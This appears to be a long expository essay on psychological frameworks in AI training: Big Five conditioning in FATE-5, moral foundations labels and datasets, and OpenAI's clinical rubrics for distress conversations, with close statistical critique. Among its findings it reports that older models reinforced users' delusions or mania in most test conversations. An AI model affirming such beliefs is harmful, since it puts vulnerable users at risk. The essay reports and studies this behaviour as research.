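### Three uses of the Big Five in FATE-5

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026) kept the continuous scores. The system takes a target profile of five numbers from 0 to 100, such as 80 for extraversion and 50 for the other four traits. A small neural network called an encoder converts the profile into 64 vectors, which the language model receives before the conversation as if they were words. The team applied this to three open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The training uses the Big Five in three places.

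**Labelled dialogue.** The encoder learns from about 46,000 examples, each with a profile, a context and a reply. About 30,000 come from Big5Chat, a dataset in which speakers were told to show a high or low level of one trait. Cho and colleagues labelled the other four traits neutral. But a speaker who tries to sound very outgoing may also sound friendly and carefree, which would make the neutral labels for agreeableness and neuroticism wrong.

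The other 16,000 come from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments by users whose Big Five scores are known. Each comment is labeled with its author's scores, so if someone with a neuroticism score of 85 writes "Thanks, that fixed it", the encoder is trained on that comment as an example of high neuroticism. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and four small models could judge if each trait was present, and none did so reliably across PANDORA and two other datasets. The median text in the study's PANDORA sample had only 25 words. Those models are now old, but even a newer model can't identify a trait from a short comment that contains no evidence of it.

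**Questionnaire answers.** The encoder also learns to make the model fill in two Big Five questionnaires as a person with the target profile would. No such person exists for most profiles, so the team calculated the answers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the answer is

1 + 4 × (target ÷ 100), rounded to a whole number

For statements that describe the opposite of the trait, the expected answer is 5 − 4 × (target ÷ 100). A model with an extraversion target of 75 should answer 4 to "is talkative" and 2 to "is reserved".

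This formula gives the same answer to every question about a trait, except that it reverses the answer to some. It sets the remainder in the factor analysis equation, the part of an answer that the trait doesn't explain, to zero. Real people's answers always have a remainder. An extravert, for example, may be talkative but hate parties. The trained character has no such quirks and resembles Allport's average person, whom he thought no individual matched.

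**Preference pairs.** The first two steps made the characters' speech less natural, so the team added a round of preference training. The model wrote five candidate replies for each of 200 random profiles. A larger language model rated how natural each reply was and estimated the speaker's five scores from it. The reward was

reward = naturalness − λ × distance from the target profile

where λ sets how much the profile matters. The distance is the root mean square error, which squares the five differences, averages them and takes the square root. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a preference pair.

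For example, the target might be 80 for extraversion and 50 for the other four traits. The judge gives one reply 75 for naturalness and estimates that its profile matches the target exactly, so its reward is 75. Another reply gets 100 for naturalness, but the judge estimates its extraversion at 30 and its other traits at 50. The distance is √(50² ÷ 5), or 22.4, so with λ = 1 the reward is 77.6. The second reply gets the higher reward although it sounds introverted, because the error in one trait is averaged over all five. With λ = 2, its reward would be 55.3, lower than the first reply's.

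The results show the same trade-off. In tests on Llama-3-8B, one of the three models, raising λ from 1 to 2 made the traits easier to recognise but reduced the naturalness rating from 43.0 to 32.5. Naturalness also fell, to 19.4, when λ was set to 0. The judge had only five levels for naturalness, so most candidates tied and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a usable pair.

### What human raters noticed

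Cho and colleagues tested the characters by having two of them talk for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait, such as making friends for extraversion. Raters then chose which character showed more of the trait, so guessing would be right half the time. They also rated how natural the conversation was. The team recruited 59 people to rate 50 conversations from Llama-3-8B, ten for each method, and also used three language models to rate a larger set.

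| Method | Trait recognised, people (%) | Naturalness, people (0–100) | Trait recognised, AI judges (%) | Naturalness, AI judges (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction with the five scores | 73.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 39.4 |
| Steering (changing the model's internal activations) | 78.5 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 2.6 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 43.0 |

FATE-5 produces clearly more natural conversations than steering, but its advantage over a written instruction is less certain. People recognised the trait about five percentage points more often with FATE-5 but found the conversations somewhat less natural, and ten conversations per method are too few to draw firm conclusions from either difference. In a separate comparison by the AI judges, a slightly different written instruction reached 69.0% for traits and 46.2 for naturalness. A developer who can tolerate a weaker character may therefore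 not need the training.

The raters saw a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic" instead of the trait's name. This suits the Big Five, which came from the adjectives people use to describe one another. If strangers call a character outgoing, it is extraverted in the descriptive sense, whatever produces its words.

When the team left out the questionnaire answers, the AI judges recognised the trait only 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. FATE-5's characters therefore get much of their recognisable personality from answers generated by a formula. The labelled dialogue was still useful, since two competing methods trained on it without questionnaires reached 66.7% and 77.0% on the same model.

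### A second questionnaire from the same theory

Cho and colleagues also gave the trained models two Big Five questionnaires they had kept out of training. They varied one trait's target from 0 to 100, held the others at 50, and compared the target with the questionnaire score. The correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three models, whether the model had to reply with a single digit or answered conversationally.

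A high correlation shows that the score rises with the target, but the score could still be consistently too high or too low, so the team also measured the distance between the target and the recovered profile for 25 random profiles. This distance averaged 8.9 to 12.4 points, depending on the model. Always answering 50 would give a distance of about 28.9 points, and written instructions gave 18.0 to 25.4. None of the competing methods involved training on questionnaires, which probably accounts for part of FATE-5's lead.

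The models applied the five numbers to new statements and a new way of asking, so they had not simply memorised the right answer to each training question. They also kept the traits distinct enough to recover whole profiles. This is good evidence that the method gives developers dependable control over how a character describes itself.

The results cannot confirm the five-trait theory, because all four questionnaires are built on it. Each sorts its questions into the same five traits, so none could reveal a sixth trait or show that two of the five belong together. One of the two new questionnaires, the BFI-2, is a revision of one used in training. Cui and colleagues' models also gave the expected answers to a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which is no evidence that people fall into 16 types. A HEXACO questionnaire would be a more informative test for FATE-5, since it would show what happens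 to honesty when developers adjust the other traits.

The questionnaires' good record with people doesn't establish that they are valid for chatbots. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using a model to assess people, using it to simulate people and assessing the model itself, and warn that each needs its own standards of evidence. FATE-5's models agree with "I am talkative" because developers trained them to give that answer when the extraversion target is high.

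### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues offer the best-known defence of personality tests for language models. In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025), they treat a test's validity as something to check for each model, with the methods psychologists use for people. Chen and colleagues report that Serapio-García's team found the tests reliable and valid for some models in a 2023 version of the work. That finding answers the objection that we can never learn anything about a model from a questionnaire written for people, but it doesn't justify using one on a new model without checking that it is valid there.

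*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) examines whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. The study tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, and tests of whether the model gives in to social pressure, whether it is honest about its own confidence, and whether it shows implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered either Big Five questions or questions about the specific behaviour. For the card game, a Big Five question might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific one asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully.

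The specific questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions are the most direct guide to what they will do. On the first three tasks, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour. Even the best Big Five trait on each of those tasks reached only 0.06 to 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the bias task, however, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers (a correlation of −0.59). The researchers had expected a mismatch between intention and behaviour on this task, because people who try to suppress a bias often show a similar mismatch.

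The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the Big Five. Broad traits predict single actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, because they describe tendencies across many situations and one card game is a single situation. Kocielnik and colleagues also varied each model mainly by changing its random settings and system prompt wording, which may not have changed its personality scores enough to affect behaviour. FATE-5 changes those scores deliberately and by large amounts, but nobody has yet tested its characters on these tasks.

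The 0.40 may be inflated. The models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, so a question about playing carefully may have prompted them to play carefully. When the researchers put the two into separate conversations, the correlation for social pressure fell from 0.47 to −0.07. It fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, and from 0.22 to 0.12 for the card game. With the tasks combined, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive link.

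In a further experiment, the most relevant to chatbot characters, the models played 30 written personas. The personas made the models' answers to the specific questions more consistent between conversations, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. A trained character might do better than a written persona.

Serapio-García and colleagues could accept all of this. A test can be a reliable and valid measure of the personality a model shows in its text without predicting how the model plays cards. Such a test is enough for a game developer who wants a shopkeeper to sound grumpy. A bank that wants a cautious financial assistant needs to know how the assistant handles money, and a high conscientiousness score is poor evidence of that. The bank would learn more by giving the assistant a series of risky investment decisions, in conversations where nobody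 has already asked it whether it is careful.

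## Moral foundations as labels for right and wrong

Developers need to teach chatbots which replies are morally acceptable. They can show a model good and bad replies without explaining the difference, but the model may learn only to avoid certain words. Some researchers therefore label each example with the moral concern at stake, such as fairness or loyalty. They often take these labels from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt began developing with Craig Joseph in 2004 and later extended with Jesse Graham and others.

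### Six kinds of moral concern

Haidt had argued that people judge right and wrong mainly by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Moral foundations theory is an account of where those intuitions come from. According to the theory, evolution prepared people to care about a few recurring problems, such as protecting children and spotting cheats, and each culture builds its own rules on these innate "foundations". Here "innate" means that a foundation exists in rough form before experience, which can then strengthen or weaken it. The theory therefore predicts that cultures share the same concerns but give them different weight.

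The original list had five foundations, and Haidt's team later added liberty. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, quotes an example of each from a set of scenarios that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015:

| Foundation | Concern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering | A teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
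| Fairness | Justice, and not cheating | A student copies a classmate's answers in an exam |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | Respecting leaders, parents and traditions | A girl takes the car after her curfew, against her father's orders |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Keeping the body and sacred things uncontaminated | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |
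| Liberty | Freedom from other people's control | A man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party |

Haidt's team calls care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and calls loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives valued all five more evenly. The theory became popular largely as an explanation of political disagreement.

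Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the list of foundations in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality, a concern for equal outcomes, and proportionality, a concern that people get what they deserve. Liberals valued equality more, while conservatives valued proportionality more, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). The team is also exploring liberty and property as additional domains, according to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*.

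### Cooperation and harm as rival explanations

Property already has a place in a rival theory, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry's "morality as cooperation". Curry starts from the problems of cooperation that biologists and game theorists have identified, and argues that people consider an act good when it helps solve one of them. This yields seven domains: helping relatives, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. Purity is missing because it doesn't correspond to a kind of cooperation. Curry can claim that the seven domains follow from a general principle, whereas Haidt's team assembled its list from several sources. A supporter of Haidt can reply that many people moralise food, sex and sacred objects, so a list without purity leaves out part of what a theory of morality should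 explain.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein reject separate foundations. They argue that people judge every act against one template, in which someone deliberately harms a vulnerable victim. The more harm people perceive, the more immoral the act seems.

People condemn the man with the frozen chicken although he hurts nobody, which seems to contradict the theory. Gray and Schein answer that those who condemn him do see a victim, perhaps the man himself or whoever eats the dinner. This answer would make the theory untestable if condemnation itself counted as proof of perceived harm. To avoid that, researchers can ask people separately how wrong an act is and how much harm it does, then check whether the answers match.

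### Does the questionnaire find five foundations?

Most evidence about the theory's categories comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments. If the original theory is right, the answers should group into five factors, as answers to Big Five personality questionnaires do.

Results across cultures have been mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures* tested a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies and found support for at least five factors. But the questions loaded differently in WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, so comparing countries' scores is risky.

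Other studies did not find the five factors. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, could not reproduce them with a Dutch translation given to 1,496 students. Iurino and Saucier (2020) found that the questionnaire didn't converge well across 27 countries, according to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* reviews other mixed results and notes that failures seem especially common outside WEIRD countries, though the Dutch result shows that culture can't be the only cause.

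Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models on samples totalling 11,496 people and found that none fitted adequately. Their own model kept care and fairness but replaced the three binding foundations with five: loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, hierarchy, purity and sanctity. Atari and colleagues, using a new questionnaire they had written, instead split fairness and kept the three binding foundations whole. As with the Big Five, the number of factors depends partly on the questions asked.

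Researchers are still testing the new questionnaire. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, March 2026) describes a plan to try a German version on about 1,200 people. Even a perfect result would not show that the foundations are innate, since people could also learn to group moral concerns this way.

### From word lists to labelled posts

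The first tool for finding moral foundations in text was the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words that researchers had assigned to each virtue and vice. A program counts how often these words appear in a text. The method is easy to run but crude, because it would count "betrayed" as a sign of disloyalty even in "his accent betrayed him".

Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), replaced the counts with human judgments. Thirteen undergraduates labelled 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of them read each tweet and either chose among ten labels (a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations) or marked it as non-moral. Ten of the thirteen described themselves as at least slightly liberal.

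Moral language is rare on Twitter, so for each topic the team used software to score tweets by their similarity to words associated with each virtue and vice, then took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each, plus 500 that scored near average. A tweet that expressed a moral concern missing from the theory was less likely to be selected, so the corpus can't show whether the list of foundations is complete.

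Agreement between the annotators depends heavily on how one calculates it. Hoover and colleagues report an ordinary kappa and an adjusted one, which sets chance agreement at one half:

adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

For betrayal in tweets about All Lives Matter, ordinary kappa was 0.06 and adjusted kappa was 0.88. The adjusted figure means that annotators gave the same answer 94% of the time. But only 40 of the 4,424 tweets received the label, so annotators were mostly agreeing that a tweet showed no betrayal. Hoover and colleagues consider the adjusted figures reasonably high. Ordinary kappa is more useful to a developer who wants examples of betrayal, because it shows that annotators agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

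Rarity doesn't explain every low agreement score. About 39% of the All Lives Matter tweets were ultimately labeled non-moral, but annotators barely agreed on whether a tweet was about morality, with a kappa of 0.02 and an adjusted kappa of 0.16 for that label.

The team kept any label that at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen, so two votes out of four were enough. On election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% of the moral labels had votes from exactly half of them. Hoover and colleagues had avoided pressing for consensus because they feared it would hide real differences in moral judgment, but the combined labels also hide those differences.

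The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (2022) contains nearly 18,000 comments and follows the revised theory. Its annotators labelled equality and proportionality separately and could choose "thin morality" for a moral comment that fitted no foundation. Later users often discarded these distinctions. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) merged equality and proportionality back into fairness to match older datasets. It also treated thin morality as the absence of every foundation, which gave a comment such as "that's just wrong" the same training labels as a comment with no moral content.

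The rule for combining annotators' answers can even reverse a study's conclusion. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54% of the Reddit comments about loyalty and 70% of those about sanctity, and they concluded that language models underdetect moral content. A month later, they published *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which estimated the true labels from all the answers and each annotator's apparent reliability. By that method, the same model missed 9% for loyalty and 8% for sanctity, and they concluded that models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators.

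If one of three annotators links a comment to loyalty, the comment is a positive case under the first rule and probably a negative one under the second. The prompts may also have differed. The second study also treated the model as another annotator, so the model's answers, along with the human annotators' answers, helped determine the labels used to score it.

### Rules of thumb for people and chatbots

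In two larger datasets, people wrote down the moral rule they would apply. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave crowdworkers 104,000 one-sentence situations, mostly from Reddit and an advice column, and collected 292,000 rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then described each rule on 12 dimensions, including legality, cultural pressure and moral foundations. Forbes and colleagues say the foundations describe "culturally innate moral reasoning", although they limit their study to English-speaking cultures in North America.

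"Social Chemistry 101" introduced a model, the Neural Norm Transformer, that writes and labels rules for new situations. Its labels for news headlines differed between outlets in ways that matched moral foundations theory's predictions about politics. The foundation labels determined which concerns the model could report, but not which outlets would score higher on them, so the match is some evidence that the labels pick up real differences in language.

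In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to chatbots. They gave questions from Reddit to three chatbots, and 186 American crowdworkers wrote 99,000 rules about 38,000 of the resulting exchanges. In one exchange, the chatbot claims to smoke marijuana illegally because it helps with anxiety. Workers' rules included "Breaking the law is wrong", which falls under authority, and "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which falls under liberty. The workers also recorded whether the reply agreed with their rule and wrote a revised reply that agreed with it or was at least neutral.

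The theory influenced the data before anyone labelled it. Ziems and colleagues kept a question only if it and its top Reddit answer contained words from an expanded moral foundations dictionary, and they filtered the chatbots' replies the same way. Workers had to pass a test on the foundations and on how to write rules. Only a quarter of them leaned conservative.

New workers checked the labels by reading each rule without the conversation. Their answers matched the original foundation labels with F1 scores ranging from 31 out of 100 for sanctity to 57 for care. A trained classifier scored between 41 and 75. Ziems and colleagues take the classifier's scores as a sign that the categories are consistent and useful. But as with FER2013, a classifier that outscores people may only have learned one group's labelling habits.

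Researchers have used some of these datasets for training and others only for testing:

| Dataset | Models trained on it | Models tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter and Reddit corpora | Classifiers that detect foundations | The same classifiers, and language models |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Models that write and label moral rules | The same models |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Models that write and label rules, and models that correct replies | The same kinds of model |
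| MFTCXplain | None | Language models |
| Clifford's scenarios | None | Language models |

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The models predicted the moral labels poorly (F1 below 0.35). Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. Their kappas were above 0.6, far higher than most in the Twitter corpus, but the annotators had discussed their disagreements first. In the other languages, the score measures how well a model matches one person's labels.

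### Explaining a reply by its foundation

In January 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues included moral foundations theory in the text that a model learns to write, in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*. They worried that models learn to reject offensive words without recognising the same idea in polite language. A model might refuse a call to shoot immigrants but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home".

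Their training data starts with 23,600 examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus, each with a prompt, a chatbot's reply, the foundations that workers chose, their judgment of the reply and, where needed, a revised reply. The researchers gave all of this to a DeepSeek model, with a one-line definition of each foundation, and asked it to:

1. list the actions that the reply mentions or implies
2. describe their consequences
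3. explain why the given foundations underlie the reply
4. explain why the reply agrees or disagrees with those foundations
5. if it disagrees, explain which actions to change to reach the revised reply.

They then fine-tuned three small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on DeepSeek's explanations. For replies with openly offensive words, they used a simpler method that only identifies the problem words.

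In steps 3 and 4, the prompt already contains the foundations and the judgment, so DeepSeek doesn't have to work them out. If a worker had labelled the marijuana reply as a matter of purity instead of authority, DeepSeek would probably have explained that label just as fluently. The fine-tuned model learns to produce such explanations without being given the foundations or the judgment, so it also learns any mistakes in the workers' labels.

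Step 2 also fits the theory badly. Haidt uses cases like the frozen chicken to argue that people condemn some acts regardless of their consequences. A model trained to describe consequences first will have to find some even in these cases, which is closer to what Gray and Schein think people do.

The researchers tested the models on correcting harmful replies that other models had given to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. A GPT model judged whether the corrected reply was still harmful:

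| Base model | Fine-tuned without explanations | Fine-tuned on ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Fine-tuned on foundation explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 88.3% | 70.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 88.9% | 76.6% | 91.2% |

The foundation explanations worked clearly better than ordinary reasoning, but compared with training without explanations, they gave a large improvement only for the smallest model. Combining them with the simpler method for offensive words gave all three models their best results, between 90.0% and 94.4%.

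The experiment can't show that moral foundations caused the improvement. The ordinary reasoning left out both the foundations and the questions about actions and consequences, and nobody tried the five steps with another theory's categories. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced one model's predicted foundations with the workers' labels, and its score for judging replies rose from 0.656 to 0.676. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the model uses the foundations. The small change could mean that the predicted foundations were already mostly right, or that the model's judgment barely depends on them.

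When they also replaced the actions the model had identified with random ones, the corrected replies resembled the original immoral content more closely. This suggests that identifying the right action matters for the correction. Identifying the action would work with any of the three moral theories.

### One complaint under three theories

Suppose a user writes, "Dad left his boat to my brother and me. My brother sold it without telling me and kept the money." The chatbot replies that the brother probably needed the money and the user should let it go. Annotators who follow the three theories might label the example as follows:

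| Theory | Label | Explanation that the model learns | If the brother had sent half the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Fairness, perhaps loyalty | The reply excuses one heir for taking both shares | The shares are equal, so the fairness violation may disappear |
| Morality as cooperation | Property and helping relatives | The reply excuses selling something that partly belonged to someone else | The sale still violates the user's property |
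| Perceived harm | The brother harmed the user, moderately severe | The reply ignores what the user lost | The answer depends on how much the boat meant to the user |

The revised reply would also depend on the theory. The first theory might lead to a reply that the brother owes the user half the money, the second to a reply that he had no right to sell the boat without asking, and the third to a question about what losing the boat has meant to the user. All three models would correct the original reply, so a test that only checked for a correction would not distinguish them. But they could give different advice to the next user, whose brother did share the money.

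The theories don't determine these labels. An annotator using moral foundations could add liberty, because the brother took a decision away from the user, and would then object to the sale even if he shared the money. This flexibility is convenient for developers, but the labels are poor evidence for the theory because an annotator can usually find a foundation that fits. Gray and Schein could also keep words such as "fairness" as names for kinds of perceived harm, without accepting that each has its own innate basis.

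The 2023 revision would matter if the brother had paid for the boat's repairs for ten years. Equality would still give each heir half, while proportionality might give the brother more. Chen and colleagues define fairness as wanting people "treated equally or equitably", which covers both answers, so training a model on that label doesn't help it choose between them.

### Models compared with American adults

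Kirgis used the theory to compare 21 language models from six companies with American adults. Most of the models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were from 2024 and early 2025. Each rated 116 of Clifford's scenarios from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. The human ratings came from Clifford's 2015 study, whose sample Kirgis describes as nationally representative.

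The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For most companies, the larger and newer models were further from the human average. Kirgis describes the overall pattern as a liberal slant.

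Kirgis calls the results preliminary, partly because the study used few questions and model answers. The 116 scenarios cover six foundations and a set of harmless breaches of convention, so each category has about 17 on average. Asking a model the same question ten times gives a better estimate of its answer but does not add scenarios, so a few unusual scenarios could shift the average for a whole foundation.

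Kirgis also checked whether the models' ratings for the different foundations correlated as the theory predicts. As expected, models that gave high ratings for loyalty violations also tended to do so for authority and sanctity. But care ratings were not strongly correlated with fairness ratings, and correlated instead with sanctity and authority ratings. Kirgis suggests that companies' efforts to prevent toxic replies may explain this. If so, a model's "care" score may partly measure its safety training. The study doesn't establish where in training any of the differences arose. It also examined only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the foundations appear in their internal activations.

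Whether the pattern counts as a liberal slant depends on the version of the theory. In the earlier version, a student who copies exam answers violates the fairness foundation, so a model that judges the student harshly looks more liberal. Under the 2023 revision, the same scenario seems to be about proportionality, because the student gets a grade without earning it. Conservatives value proportionality more, so the same rating could make the model look more conservative. Kirgis would need to sort the fairness scenarios into the two new categories to learn which way the models lean on each.

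Morality as cooperation has no purity domain, so under that theory a mild rating for the man with the frozen chicken would not count as a missing value. Gray and Schein might say that the models treat that case as less harmful than people do. Kirgis also suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. If the employee who jokes about a bad year is telling the truth, the models' ratings may reflect a preference for honesty that has little to do with politics.

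*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* finds that the gap between liberals and conservatives also depends on which group a question mentions. This is a smaller problem for Kirgis than for researchers who use the original questionnaire, because Clifford's team wrote the scenarios to avoid references to particular social groups.

The result also depends on the baseline. Hoover and colleagues' annotators scored 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness on a scale from 0 to 5, but only 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. Compared with people like them, the same models might show no liberal slant, or even a conservative one. A sample from another country, or from the United States in 2026, could also change the result.

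The differences between the models' ratings and those of Clifford's American sample would remain under any theory. The models rated the employee's joke as less wrong than the Americans did, and reporting this does not require moral foundations. The difference shows bias only if the Americans' average is the right standard for a chatbot, and Kirgis leaves open whether matching a human baseline should be the goal.

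## Clinical rubrics for conversations about distress

Developers ask clinicians how a model should reply to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, because average public opinion would be a poor standard. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped it improve GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, for such conversations. The work covered both psychosis, which psychiatrists have diagnosed for well over a century, and "emotional reliance on AI", a concept only a few years old.

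### From written guides to a new model

OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the features of a kind of sensitive conversation and describe desired and undesired replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) summarises three of them. The first covers psychosis, mania and milder signals such as isolated delusions, where the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. The second covers self-harm and suicide, where the model should direct people to crisis lines and professional help. The third covers emotional reliance and distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

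Some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies to prompts. Others analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from several models or gave general advice. OpenAI then used post-training, the stage that follows next-word prediction, to make the model's replies fit the taxonomies more closely. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement how it used each kind of clinical work in training. The ideal replies would suit supervised fine-tuning, and the safety ratings could be used to train a reward model.

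In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that passing planes are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges the fear but replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers grounding exercises, explains that anxious or overwhelmed people can have such feelings, and suggests talking to a friend, a mental health professional, or a doctor if the thoughts persist.

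Psychiatrists have long regarded the experience of inserted thoughts as a characteristic symptom of psychosis. A psychiatrist who cares most about early treatment might want the model to urge a medical assessment. Another might worry that a frightened user would close the chat at the first mention of psychiatry. This reply only lists a doctor among several options, so a designer who calls it ideal has sided with the second psychiatrist.

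### What the 92% measures

OpenAI published three kinds of result for each taxonomy:

| Measure | Judge | Compared with | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test replies that comply with the taxonomy | Automated graders | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Undesired replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | down 39% | down 52% | down 42% |
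| Non-compliant replies in real use | OpenAI's estimate | GPT-5 of August 2025 | down 65% | down 65% | down about 80% |

The rise from 27% to 92% is weak evidence that the replies were clinically good. OpenAI wrote the taxonomy, trained the model to follow it and measured how well the model did so. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the graders were language models that checked replies for content OpenAI's policies disallow. A model that followed the taxonomy would still score 92% even if the taxonomy contained bad advice.

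OpenAI also built the psychosis and reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it exaggerates how much newer models improve. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better overall.

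Independent tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2 to 36% for the newest models.

The clinicians' comparison is more informative about quality than the compliance score, but it was between the new GPT-5 and GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated test compared two versions of GPT-5. If the August version of GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement had they compared the two GPT-5 versions. OpenAI also gives only the relative reduction, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired replies went from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

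### What 74% agreement hides

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How good this is depends on how many replies they considered acceptable, a figure OpenAI doesn't give. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows how much this matters. The table takes 74%, the middle of the range, and assumes that two clinicians each accept the same share of replies:

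| Assumed share of acceptable replies | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 74% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19 |
| 85% | 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% | (0.74 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = −0.02 |

The clinicians' agreement is moderate if each accepts 50% of the replies, but no better than chance if each accepts 85%. These acceptance rates are hypothetical, so none of these kappas is an estimate of OpenAI's. Readers could calculate the actual kappa if OpenAI published the number of replies that each clinician accepted.

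### Psychiatrists who disagree, and a rubric that helps them agree

Psychiatrists can disagree even after practising with the same rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight scales from 1 to 5, after a 90-minute joint practice session. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor.

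The psychiatrists agreed least on the scale for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2, so their average was usually 3, a score neither would consider right.

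Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was worse for suicide than for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Their evidence on harm is also hard to interpret, because they describe 5 as the best score on every scale in the methods section but treat a high harm score as a sign of greater danger in the results. If 5 is the best score, the psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the least harm.

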